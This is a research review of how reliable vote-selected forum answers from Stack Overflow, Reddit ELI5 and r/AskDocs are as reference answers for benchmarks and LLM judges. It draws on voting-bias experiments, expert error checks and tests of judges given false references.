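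Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to separate the influence of early votes and position from that of answer quality. They used an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause but affects the outcome in no other way. Theirs was how early an answer arrived compared with its rivals, which influences its first votes and its position but, they argue, not its quality. Compared with this method, ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the effect of initial position by a factor of up to 1.9. Some of the apparent copying of earlier voters is therefore good answers attracting votes both early and late.

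The method fails if faster answers differ in quality from slower ones for reasons that also affect later votes. Dev and colleagues adjust for the reputation that answerers earned from their answers, which they admit is an imperfect measure of expertise. But their results fit those of *The myopia of crowds*, where an answer's age and order of arrival mattered little once the model included its position on the page. Answering first seems to help mainly by putting an answer at the top early.

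Dev and colleagues also found that gold badges, which appear next to the answerer's name, raised an answer's score by 1.6 to 2.2 times the amount estimated with ordinary regression. Reputation points had only a small effect.

### One vote at random

The most direct way to test whether early votes change later ones is to add some at random. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, did this on an unnamed news site, manipulating the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. An early positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. After an early negative vote, users tended to correct the rating. The site showed comments by date, not by score, so the extra vote could not have worked by moving a comment up the page.

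Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit, where votes do affect position. A program gave each new post or comment one upvote, one downvote or no vote, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

| Experiment | Effect of one early upvote on the final score | Effect of one early downvote |
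|---|---|---|
| News site, comments in date order | +25% | Other users corrected it |
| Reddit, 93,019 posts | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit, 96,486 comments | No significant change in the average | −37% |

The Reddit comments are the closest match to ELI5, whose reference replies are also Reddit comments. A single early upvote had little effect on a comment's score, but a single early downvote often lowered it sharply, probably because Reddit hides low-ranked comments in long threads. A dataset that keeps the highest-scoring reply may therefore miss a better one that somebody voted down in its first minutes. The experiment also covered replies to other replies, so the effect on direct answers to a question could differ.

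### When the better answer cannot overtake

*Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues, 2020) tested whether good answers always win in the end despite these effects, using questions that have an objective answer, such as how many dots a picture contains. Participants choosing between two answers picked the first one 52% of the time, and 59% of the time when a randomly assigned label marked it as the most popular.

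To explain the choices, the researchers assumed that some people guess at random, a share *t* of the others take the top answer whatever it says, and the rest judge on merit. Suppose that the worse answer is at the top, and that a share *m* of those who judge on merit prefer the better one. Random guesses split evenly, so the worse answer keeps getting most of the new votes, and stays at the top, if

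*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *m*) > ½, which is the same as *m* < 1 / (2(1 − *t*))

The 59% result implies that *t* is at least 0.18, which puts the threshold at 61% or higher. If only 55% of people can tell which answer is better, a worse answer that gets to the top first can stay there indefinitely. Similarly, in simulations by Burghardt and colleagues, ranking by popularity reliably identified the better answer only when the gap in quality was large enough.

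The formula also applies when few readers can see a fault. Suppose one reader in five notices that an answer turns off a security check, and the other four prefer it because it is shorter. Then *m* is 20%, and the insecure answer wins even if nobody pays attention to position.

### Working code and secure code

The best evidence that people miss this kind of fault comes from a 2016 experiment by Acar and colleagues, first published as *You Get Where You're Looking for*. They gave 54 people with Android experience, mostly students, four programming tasks and 20 to 30 minutes for each. One task was to connect securely to a server whose certificate had the wrong name, and another was to store a user's password on the phone. Each task could be solved in at least one secure way and one insecure way. Depending on their group, participants could use only Stack Overflow, only the official Android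 documentation, only two books, or anything they liked. The instructions did not mention security as a goal.

| Allowed source | Tasks solved with working code | Secure solutions | Insecure solutions | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 (67%) | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Books | 37 (66%) | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 21 (40%) | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Free choice | 29 (just over half) | 19 | 10 | 66% |

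The Stack Overflow group produced 14 more working solutions than the documentation group but the same number of secure ones, so it had 14 more insecure solutions. Its share of secure solutions was significantly lower than those of the documentation and book groups, but the difference from the free-choice group could be due to chance.

Participants did not mention security in 79% of the tasks, although the researchers had asked them to think aloud. The 14 professional programmers solved more tasks than the others, but their working code was no more likely to be secure. Some participants saw the danger and used the code anyway, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" before pasting a snippet. Only three of the ten threads whose code was all insecure included any discussion of the risk.

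The participants were in much the same position as an asker, although they did not vote or accept answers. They had an error message and little time, and could see when the error went away. These conditions may explain why askers accepted insecure answers about as often as secure ones in the sample that Chen and colleagues read.

Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found at least a 22.8% chance that one of Google's top three results for cryptography code leads to an insecure Stack Overflow example. When they reordered the results by security, developers submitted code that was more secure and more likely to work.

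### Faults that trying the code reveals

Whether voting catches a label error thus depends heavily on whether readers can see the fault. The examples in this table are invented.

| Question | What readers see when they try the answer | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How do I sort this list by date? | Whether the list comes out in the right order | Failure on empty lists or unusual dates |
| How do I get rid of this error? | Whether the error goes away | A check that the answer has switched off |
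| How do I store passwords? | Whether users can log in | A weak method that lets a thief recover the passwords |
| Which function adds a row to a table? | Whether it works on today's version | Its removal in a later version |
| Why is the sky blue? | Nothing, because there is no code to run | Any mistake in a plausible explanation |

For the first kind of question, votes seem to carry real information. When Burghardt and colleagues averaged out the effect of position, participants preferred much the same answers whether they saw two or eight (rank correlations of 0.74 with scores and 0.58 without). They were evidently responding to the text, although people can agree on a wrong answer. In *The myopia of crowds*, voters already favoured the answer that the asker later accepted. This is some evidence that voters and askers agree, but it is not conclusive because the askers could see the votes.

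Readers' comments also lead to some repairs of hidden faults, as with the C answer about trimming spaces. Among the threads that Acar and colleagues examined, those that discussed security had a median of 16 upvotes, compared with 3 for the others. Voters may value such discussion, or popular threads may just attract more answers, some of which mention security.

The most trustworthy reference answers are therefore likely to be those to narrow programming questions that give an input, the expected output and the software version. An asker who tried a wrong answer to such a question would usually have noticed the error. Trust should be higher still if the thread had several answers, since the asker could choose among them. However, benchmark builders need votes least for these questions, because they are also the easiest to write tests for.

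Accepted answers to questions about security, old libraries or the reasons for something deserve less trust, even when they have high scores. None of these experiments measured how often accepted answers are wrong for each kind of question, so this ordering is inferred from what readers can check. Someone building an evaluation could test it by having specialists check equal samples of answers of each kind.

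## Expert checks of Reddit explanations used as reference answers

Most questions in ELI5 ask for an explanation, such as why the sky is blue, so the readers whose votes pick the reference answers cannot check them by running code.

Several research groups have had people read samples of Reddit replies. Some asked whether a reply addressed the question, and others asked experts which of two replies they preferred, so none of their figures directly measures the share of replies that are false.

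### What the 94.5% covers

Fan and colleagues judged that 94.5% of the references fully addressed the question, which is the most favourable figure. They read each reply beside a "support document", a set of passages that a search program had picked from the web, which contained the complete answer for only 65% of the questions. At least 29.5% of the references were therefore judged complete although the document could not fully confirm them. The 94.5% figure describes how completely the replies seemed to answer the questions, and is weak evidence that they were true.

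Ordinary readers are not much help in judging whether technical answers are correct. Fan and colleagues asked crowd workers whether answers were correct and tried adding an "I don't know" option, which the workers chose only about 8% of the time. Given the range of subjects on the forum, it seems unlikely that they could judge the other 92%.

*How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (Xu, Li and Choi, 2022) used a stricter reading and got a lower figure. Three crowd workers checked each of 1,035 ELI5 answers and found no valid answer to the question in 10% of them. The workers also checked 100 answers that people had researched and written for WebGPT in response to ELI5 questions, and only 1% of these lacked a valid answer. The second sample is small, but the result fits WebGPT's finding that researched answers were harder to beat than Reddit replies.

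### What word overlap misses

ROUGE-L, one version of the formula that Fan and colleagues used to score models, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. It then combines the share of the model's answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. Take three invented sentences:

- Reference: "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light."
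- Answer 1: "The sky is blue because the sea reflects blue light."
- Answer 2: "Gas molecules deflect short wavelengths more than long ones."

Answer 1 is false, but seven of its 10 words appear in the same order in the nine-word reference, which gives it a ROUGE-L score of 74 out of 100. Answer 2 is correct but scores zero.

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) showed that this was a problem in practice. It used a version of ELI5 that has about 12 human replies per question and scores each answer against the reply it matches most closely. RAG and BART + DPR in the table were existing systems that look up documents before they answer.

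| Text submitted as the answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| A random reply to some other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human reply, scored against the others | 21.2 |
| The system built by Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 |

Repeating the question as the answer scored higher on ROUGE-L than both existing systems. The new system scored higher than the human replies, yet volunteers who compared the two preferred the human reply 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time. The system's score also barely changed (24.2) when Krishna and colleagues replaced the documents it had looked up with random ones. ROUGE-L did not measure whether an answer was relevant, let alone correct.

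The volunteers also had trouble judging correctness. Most were computer science graduate students, and they told the researchers that they often knew too little about the subject to assess a technical answer.

Krishna and colleagues also found that 81% of a sample of 300 test questions had a paraphrase in the training data. Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent this overlap by comparing the words in the questions, but that method misses paraphrases. The overlap makes it easier for a model to match a mistaken reference answer by repeating a reply it learned in training.

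### Questions that rest on a mistake

Some ELI5 questions assume something false. One user asked how any action can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction to balance it. The two forces act on different objects, so they don't cancel, and a good reply has to explain this.

Estimates of the share of questions with false assumptions vary with the definition. In the 2022 study, Xu, Li and Choi found that 10% of answers rejected something the question assumed. They classed 19% of question-answer pairs as invalid, counting these along with invalid answers and some badly formed questions. The 19% is not a label error rate, because a reply that corrects the asker may be an excellent reference.

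In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) also counted replies that rejected only part of an assumption, and arrived at 25%. They built a benchmark of about 8,400 ELI5 questions that tests whether a model can identify and correct false assumptions. Annotators labeled each question by reading its most upvoted comment, which Yu and colleagues considered likely to be correct. A question is therefore mislabeled if that comment accepts a false assumption or rejects a true one.

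One of the study's own examples relies on a doubtful correction. A user asked how light can bounce off objects when it has no mass. The top comment replied that light does not bounce, because an atom absorbs it first, so the benchmark lists "light bounces off objects" as false. In ordinary reflection, however, light makes the electrons across a surface move together, and their movement sends light back without single atoms absorbing it and releasing it later. "Bounce" is a fair everyday word for that, but a model that accepted the question's wording would lose a mark.

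Yu and colleagues also had people do the task. Those who could see the top comment scored 85.1 out of 100, and those who had to search the web instead scored 70.9. Yu and colleagues treat the higher score as an upper limit for models because a top comment combines the judgement of many users. The comparison is partly circular, because the annotators had used the same comments to make the labels. Yu and colleagues examined 44 errors by the people who searched the web, and attributed five to wrong labels, ten to conflicting information on the web, and 19 to disagreements about what the question assumed or whether the mistake mattered.

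### Which answer experts prefer

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired people with a degree and work experience in seven fields. These experts compared 65 pairs of human replies, one highly upvoted and one with fewer votes, and 75 pairs of a highly upvoted reply and an answer from GPT-3, a 2020 language model that OpenAI had since updated.

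*Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024) used a larger sample, 698 ELI5 questions from late 2022 and early 2023. Experts compared the top-voted reply to each question with an answer from GPT-4, which the researchers had told to write about the same number of words.

| Field | Highly upvoted reply preferred to a less upvoted one (2023) | GPT-3 preferred to an upvoted reply (2023) | GPT-4 preferred to the top reply (2024) | Agreement among experts (2024) |
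|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 50% | 65% | 67% | 0.01 |
| Chemistry | 70% | 50% | 78% | 0.20 |
| Biology | 76.7% | 53.3% | 75% | 0.36 |
| Technology | 40% | 60% | 84% | 0.53 |
| Economics | 60% | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |
| History | 80% | 24.4% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Law | 60% | 90% | 84% | 0.59 |
| Average | 62.4% | 61.8% | 80.7% | 0.36 |

The first column of percentages shows how often experts preferred the more upvoted of two replies. They did so in 62.4% of cases, but with only 65 pairs the Wilson interval runs from about 50% to 73%, so votes may be little better than chance at picking the better reply. Each field has ten pairs or fewer, so the 40% for technology means little.

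Preferences changed most in history, from clearly favoring the human reply to clearly favoring the model's. GPT-4 was a stronger model, but the human replies also differed. The 2023 study also drew on AskHistorians, another Reddit forum, and its history replies averaged 356 words, while replies in the 2024 study averaged about 100.

The last column shows how much the experts agreed, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Sachdeva and colleagues measured this on about 15% of the questions. In physics the experts agreed no more than they would by chance, so the 67% for physics may reflect taste more than knowledge. The experts were also fairly junior, aged 22 to 32 and holding or studying for a degree in the field. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's fluent and persuasive style explains some of its lead.

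Experts and crowd workers look at different things when they judge answers. Xu, Song and colleagues compared 50 written explanations from their experts with 50 from the crowd workers who had judged WebGPT's answers. Factual accuracy came up in 36 of the experts' explanations and 20 of the crowd workers'. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowd workers'. The crowd workers more often favored short answers and specific details, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. The comparison is rough because the two groups saw different questions, but it is a reason to be cautious about results such as WebGPT's 69% win rate over Reddit replies.

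### Errors marked in the text

Preferring one answer doesn't mean the other is wrong, so Sachdeva and colleagues also had the experts highlight every faulty passage and explain the fault. The experts marked about 1,800 passages across the questions and both kinds of answer, sorted into five categories: mistaken assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant material, missing information, and unhelpful references or examples.

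An answer's factual accuracy score was the share of its sentences in which experts marked no error. Human replies and GPT-4's answers both scored high on accuracy and relevance but low on completeness and on references and examples. The humans tended to wander off topic, while GPT-4 invented web links. GPT-4 had the higher overall score in all seven fields, though this score included the experts' preferences.

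Even when most sentences are accurate, many references can still contain a false one. The average ELI5 reply has 6.6 sentences, so if 5% of sentences were false and errors were independent, about 29% of replies would contain at least one false sentence (1 − 0.95^6.6). Such a sentence harms a benchmark most when the benchmark breaks the reply into separate claims.

The experts also found mistaken assumptions in questions from every field, including about 40% of those on technology and economics. They applied a broad standard. For example, one expert objected to a question about how prisoners build muscle on "terrible nutrition" because not every prison serves bad food.

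The experts also marked faults that are matters of taste. One called a reply's comparison between internet traffic and the weight of postal mail "terrible", and another wanted a fuller explanation of why electric heaters are 100% efficient. These complaints are fair for a reader who wants a thorough answer, but the forum is meant for simple explanations, and a short reply that omits something isn't necessarily a label error.

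### When the popular reply repeats a popular falsehood

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of 817 questions designed to test for imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model makes because they are common in its training text. Its questions have supporting sources, so the correct answers do not depend on votes. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

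Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. *TruthfulQA* suggests that larger models may be better at learning what their training text contains, including its falsehoods, or that the questions may exploit some other weakness of large models. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so the result doesn't show that today's largest models repeat more falsehoods. The underlying problem still affects references chosen by vote, because misconceptions that are common in training text are also common among voters.

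One reply that Sachdeva and colleagues had experts read shows how this could distort a benchmark score. The top-voted reply to a question about why some countries cannot make nuclear weapons said that the main obstacle is the fuel, that uranium is a fairly rare element, and that a bomb needs a lot of a very rare form of it. The expert marked the claim that uranium is fairly rare as false, since it occurs in recoverable amounts in many kinds of rock.

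Some evaluations now check claims one at a time. *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (2025) scores ELI5 answers by claim recall. A second model checks whether the answer supports each of several claims taken from the reference. Such a benchmark could use the uranium reply as a reference and split it into the three statements above.

| Model's answer | Claims matched | Score |
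|---|---|---|
| Repeats all three statements | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Gives the two sound statements and says that uranium is fairly common | 2 of 3 | 67% |

The better answer gets the lower score. In the earlier formula, a popular falsehood gives a high *p* and a low *b* on the same item. Claim recall improves on counting shared words because a correct answer can match the reference even if it is worded differently, but it relies even more on each statement in the reference being true.

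Citing sources for its answers protects a benchmark against popular mistakes but not against other faults. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could in principle score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators then released a corrected version. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* reported that models scored about the same on both versions, which suggests they had not been using the shortcut much.

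### Medical forums

Medicine is the only subject outside programming where specialists have measured something close to an error rate for Reddit replies. For *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, three dermatologists examined 300 posts from two Reddit forums and the top comment on each. In 93 cases (31%, Wilson interval 26% to 36%), the comment suggested a diagnosis that none of the three had given.

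Some of these comments may still have been right, since the dermatologists worked from users' photographs and all three gave the same diagnosis for only 52.3% of the posts. But a benchmark that used the top comments as reference diagnoses would contradict all three specialists on nearly a third of its items.

On r/AskDocs, users can get a "Physician" tag by sending their credentials to the moderators. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) collected the 50 most recent questions on one day in June 2025 and the most upvoted physician-tagged reply to each. Four medical practitioners rated these replies, and answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten qualities such as accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy.

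At least 45% of the ratings for the Reddit replies were negative on nine of the ten qualities. More than 90% of the ratings were positive for Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine qualities and for GPT-5 on seven. The Reddit replies did significantly worse than the models on every quality except citing sources, including accuracy.

This doesn't mean that 45% of the replies were wrong, because each rating had to reflect the most serious limitation the practitioner saw, and a doctor typing a quick reply for free has little reason to be complete or express sympathy. Some top replies may have had only a few votes, because the researchers chose the newest questions. Cornelisse and colleagues did not check the credentials themselves, and they included the replies as examples of what the public can read, not as a standard of medical care.

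Other researchers do use such replies as reference answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* (2025) tested models on 5,099 questions from MedRedQA, a dataset of r/AskDocs questions and their most upvoted expert replies. The paper says the votes reflect "a consensus on the relevance and quality of the answers". *MedScore* (2025) treats 300 physicians' replies from the same forum as a gold standard for factual accuracy. When several physicians had replied, it took either the earliest reply or the one from the physician with the most prominent mark, such as a verified specialist's. It removed posts containing links, which may have excluded some replies that cited evidence.

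*MedRedFlag* (2026) uses the forum for a more suitable purpose, testing whether a model notices a patient's mistake. From 33,090 pairs of questions and replies, an automated process selected more than 1,100 in which the physician redirected a patient who had asked the wrong question, and physicians evaluated that process. Even a brief reply can be a useful reference for this test, though it is only as reliable as the physician's correction.

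There appears to be no published measurement of how often accepted or top-voted answers on Math Stack Exchange are wrong. The error rates for medical answers can't be used as an estimate, because readers can check a proof line by line but can't examine the skin of someone asking for a diagnosis.

General Reddit questions also remain in use. *RECOM* (2026) covers 11,528 Reddit posts and gives three LLM judges the community's replies to consult as they grade. On a sample of 1,000 posts, agreement between the judges was 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for faithfulness, where 1 is perfect. The grading is therefore consistent, but all three judges saw the same replies, so a mistake in a reply could mislead them all.

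## Experiments with graders that are given the accepted answer

To measure how a reference answer affects a judge's grades, researchers have to add the reference, remove it or replace it with a false one.

### What the accepted answer adds

Shah and colleagues tested judges on 136 questions from StackEval. One of four models, among them GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama, wrote an answer to each question. Human experts compared this answer with the accepted one and graded it, and a further expert checked their grades. They used this scale:

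| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Incorrect or irrelevant, so the user has to keep searching |
| 1 | Partly correct, but with serious mistakes or gaps |
| 2 | Accurate and complete enough for the user to proceed |
| 3 | Highly accurate and detailed |

A judge model then graded the same answers on the same scale. It was always given the question and the answer to be graded. Depending on the test, it was also given the accepted answer, told to reason step by step before grading, or both. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts on whether an answer was acceptable (a grade of 2 or 3).

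| Judge | Question and answer only | With step-by-step reasoning | With the accepted answer | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.3% | 73.9% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 80.7% | 77.6% | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.7% | 76.1% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.9% | 80.1% | 81.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3% | 66.6% | 72.9% | 74.9% |

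The accepted answer helped all six judges, but only GPT-4 Turbo gained much. It gained 5.3 points, or about seven of the 136 answers, while the other judges gained one or two each. The Wilson interval for GPT-4 Turbo's 83.6% runs from about 76% to 89%.

Showing the judge an accepted answer may also stop it from favouring its own work. Without the accepted answer, two of the six judges graded their own answers slightly higher than other judges did (*p* = 0.048 and 0.039), and with it, none did. This is weak evidence, since one marginal result in six tests could easily arise by chance.

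These agreement figures can't be used to find errors in the accepted answers, because the experts also graded against those answers. Suppose an accepted answer turns off Java's certificate check. An expert who takes it as the standard may fail a model that gives a safer solution, and a judge that does the same will agree with the expert. A judge that has not seen the accepted answer might pass the safer solution, and this would count as the judge's mistake. Some of the gain in agreement may therefore come from the judge and the experts relying on the same answers.

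### When the reference is false

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones. For each question, drawn from four sets of short factual questions, they wrote two one-sentence answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. A judge that follows the reference should accept the answer that matches the reference it is given and reject the other.

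The false references were produced in two ways. A random swap replaced the correct answer with one of the same type from another question, such as a person's name for a person's name. For example, the main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

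With the true references, GPT-4o gave the expected verdict in about 97% to 99% of cases. Its accuracy fell by 27 to 49 points after random swaps and by 8 to 22 points after plausible swaps. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points. Lee and colleagues write that all thirteen of their judges lost substantial accuracy, which doesn't fit GPT-5's results.

The plausible swaps are closer to the mistakes on a forum, and the judges handled them quite differently. The table gives the results of plausible swaps on a set of science questions. Its last two columns apply these rates to models A and B from the earlier example. On the items with wrong references, A is right 50% of the time and repeats the reference's error 40% of the time, while B is right 80% of the time and repeats the error 5%.

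| Judge | Accepts the correct answer | Accepts the false answer that matches the reference | Marks for model A | Marks for model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 99.8% | 42% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 60.5% | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.2% | 97.3% | 69% | 52% |

When the reference was wrong, GPT-5 followed it almost perfectly and so rejected nearly every correct answer. GPT-4o often rejected the false answer, but it rarely accepted the correct one. Qwen2.5 tended to accept both. Model A earns more marks than model B with all three judges, although B is right far more often. The distortion formula *e*(*p* − *b*) assumes that a correct answer earns nothing when the reference is wrong, which is close to how GPT-5 and GPT-4o behaved but not how Qwen2.5 did.

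Lee and colleagues treat following the reference as the right behaviour for a judge, because this kind of evaluation defines correctness by the reference. That makes sense if somebody has verified the references. If the references are forum answers, a judge that follows them closely penalises correct answers wherever the accepted answer is wrong. A judge that overrides them grades partly from what it learned in training, so its own mistakes affect the scores, and changing the judge can change the result.

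A judge is also least likely to override a reference when it has learned the same mistake. For questions that a judge had answered wrongly, Lee and colleagues used its wrong answer as the false reference, and the judge then graded almost as accurately as with the true one. Judges trained on Stack Overflow may share many of the site's errors. The judges also followed false references more readily on questions whose answers change quickly, probably because their own knowledge of those answers was weaker. Judges might therefore rarely override an accepted answer that depends on a recent library version.

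Changing the instructions only partly helped GPT-4o. Telling it to base its verdict solely on the reference cut its loss after random swaps from 37.3 to 22.5 points on one set of questions. Asking it to reason first reduced its losses after plausible swaps, but raised its loss after random swaps on the science questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had drawn on its own knowledge.

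These experiments used one-sentence answers and references that were entirely false. Accepted answers on Stack Overflow are more often partly wrong than entirely false, as when code works but has a hidden weakness, and judges may treat such answers differently.

### When a correct answer is missing from the reference

A reference that is true but incomplete can also cause grading errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes strict errors, in which a grader rejects a correct answer, from lenient errors, in which it accepts a wrong one. On 624 answers to general-knowledge questions, a judge that saw only the reference answers made 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones. Most of the strict errors occurred where the references were incomplete.

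People then checked 400 new answers by looking up the facts, without seeing the references. About 30% of the answers labeled incorrect based on the references were correct, and about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong. If those rates held for a model that scored 70% on the benchmark, its true accuracy would be about 76% (0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.30).

One-sided errors like these can change decisions as well as benchmark scores. A model can state how likely its answer is to be correct, and developers use graded answers to choose a rule for adjusting these probabilities. In a pilot with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues chose the rules using grades from exact matching, which rejected 42% of the correct answers. When answers below 80% confidence were withheld, the chosen rules blocked 57 more correct answers per 100 than the model's unadjusted probabilities did, but only 8 more wrong ones.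 In a second test on new questions, the adjusted probabilities were slightly less accurate than the unadjusted ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

Their remedy is a grader that accepts answers matching a reference and otherwise consults facts retrieved from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so the answer under review can't influence what it finds. This grader withheld an average mark of 0.082 from correct answers, compared with 0.198 for a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict from the references alone. However, the average mark given to wrong answers rose from 0.027 to 0.073. When the references were complete, the yes-or-no judge was more accurate.

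This grader repairs incomplete references better than wrong ones. It checks a matching answer for serious false statements, but it doesn't consult the retrieved facts before accepting the match. It would also need another source for programming questions, such as a library's documentation.

### When many answers are acceptable

A single reference generally helps less when a question has more acceptable answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on news summaries in which people had already marked each sentence as correct or not. They gave the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the summary alone or with the original article, a good human-written summary, or both. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5.

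| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences it flagged as errors | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
| The reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and the reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only the reference summary worked no better than giving it nothing. Adding the reference summary to the article raised the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated a true sentence as unsupported if the reference summary didn't mention it. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same results, but all the runs used the same judge and the same set of summaries.

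The reference answer helped the judge when each question had a single correct answer. On a set of such questions, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the relevant background text, and 0.645 with neither. Some of this advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

An ELI5 explanation is more like a summary than a one-word answer. Two good explanations of why the sky is blue can contain different facts, so a judge that sees one Reddit reply may mark a model down for a true statement that the reply left out. A programming question may have only one right answer, such as the function that does a particular job, but there are often several ways to fix a crash.

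### ChatGPT's answers beside the accepted ones

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* shows how often a good programming answer differs from the accepted one. The researchers gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and labelled its answers sentence by sentence. The labelling took 216 hours, about 25 minutes per answer.

52% of the answers contained incorrect information. The graders checked each answer against the accepted one, documentation, tutorials and other sources, so an answer did not fail merely because it differed from the accepted one. But it failed if it contained a single mistake of any kind, including a misused technical term, so some of the 52% could still have helped the asker.

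They also judged 78% of the answers inconsistent with the accepted answer, but stressed that an inconsistent answer can be correct. For example, an answer that offered four solutions where the accepted answer gave one counted as inconsistent. Only 52% of the answers contained an error, so at least 26% were inconsistent but free of errors, and a grader that required consistency would have failed them. On debugging questions, almost half of the correct answers achieved the same result as the accepted answer with a different method, function or library.

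The study did not check the accepted answers sentence by sentence as it did ChatGPT's, so the 52% can't show whether ChatGPT made more mistakes than the people on the site. The figure also describes a model from 2023. GPT-4 corrected only 6 of 21 answers that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but GPT-4 is long out of date too.

Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, relied much more heavily on the accepted answer. They treated it as a stand-in for the most reliable solution and measured how similar the models' answers were to it in wording and meaning. By this measure, GPT-3.5 did better than LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta. They acknowledge that several different answers can solve the same problem. Because so many correct answers differ from the accepted one, the measure probably reflects similarity of approach and style as well as correctness.

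Readers without a reference also make mistakes, which is the best argument for giving a grader one. In the same study of ChatGPT's answers, 12 programmers, mostly students, compared ChatGPT's answers with accepted ones. They could search the web and run the code but could not look at Stack Overflow. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so 77% is about what would be expected if correctness hardly affected their choice. Participants who missed an error often said that the explanation had seemed thorough and easy to follow. An accepted answer, if correct, could have alerted them to some of these errors.

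### Better results on older questions

A model may match an accepted answer because it saw that answer in training. If so, it should do better on older questions, and three studies found that models did. Alebachew and colleagues compared questions posted before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Shah and colleagues compared results on StackEval with results on StackUnseen, a second benchmark they built from questions posted between September 2023 and May 2024. The study of GPT-3.5 compared questions from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

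| Study | Model | Measure | Older questions | Newer questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alebachew and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average rating out of 10 | 6.59 | 5.44 |
| Alebachew and colleagues | GPT-4o | Average rating out of 10 | 6.97 | 5.97 |
| Shah and colleagues | o1-preview | Acceptable answers | 95.5% | 83.0% |
| Shah and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Acceptable answers | 90.7% | 71.6% |
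| Shah and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Acceptable answers | 89.5% | 76.3% |
| Shah and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Acceptable answers | 88.0% | 61.3% |
| *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* | GPT-3.5 | Answers without errors | 53% | 42% |

Alebachew and colleagues also found answers that reproduced the accepted ones almost word for word. On a question about the Java library Ebean, the model repeated the accepted advice to replace the number type `int` with `Integer`. On another, about the testing tool WireMock, it used the accepted answer's distinctive phrase, "Stateful Behaviour". When the researchers told Claude to ignore what it knew and answer only from the project's source code, its average rating was at most about 6.1, compared with 6.5 when it answered from memory. This comparison is rough because two judges rated the answers from memory and only one rated the others.

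Memorisation is probably not the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate was 13 points lower on StackUnseen than on StackEval, even though its training data, according to Alebachew and colleagues, ends in April 2024, after most of the StackUnseen period. Newer questions may concern software that a model knows little about, or may be harder because the easy ones already have answers on the site. Newer accepted answers have also had less time to attract corrections, so more of them may be wrong.

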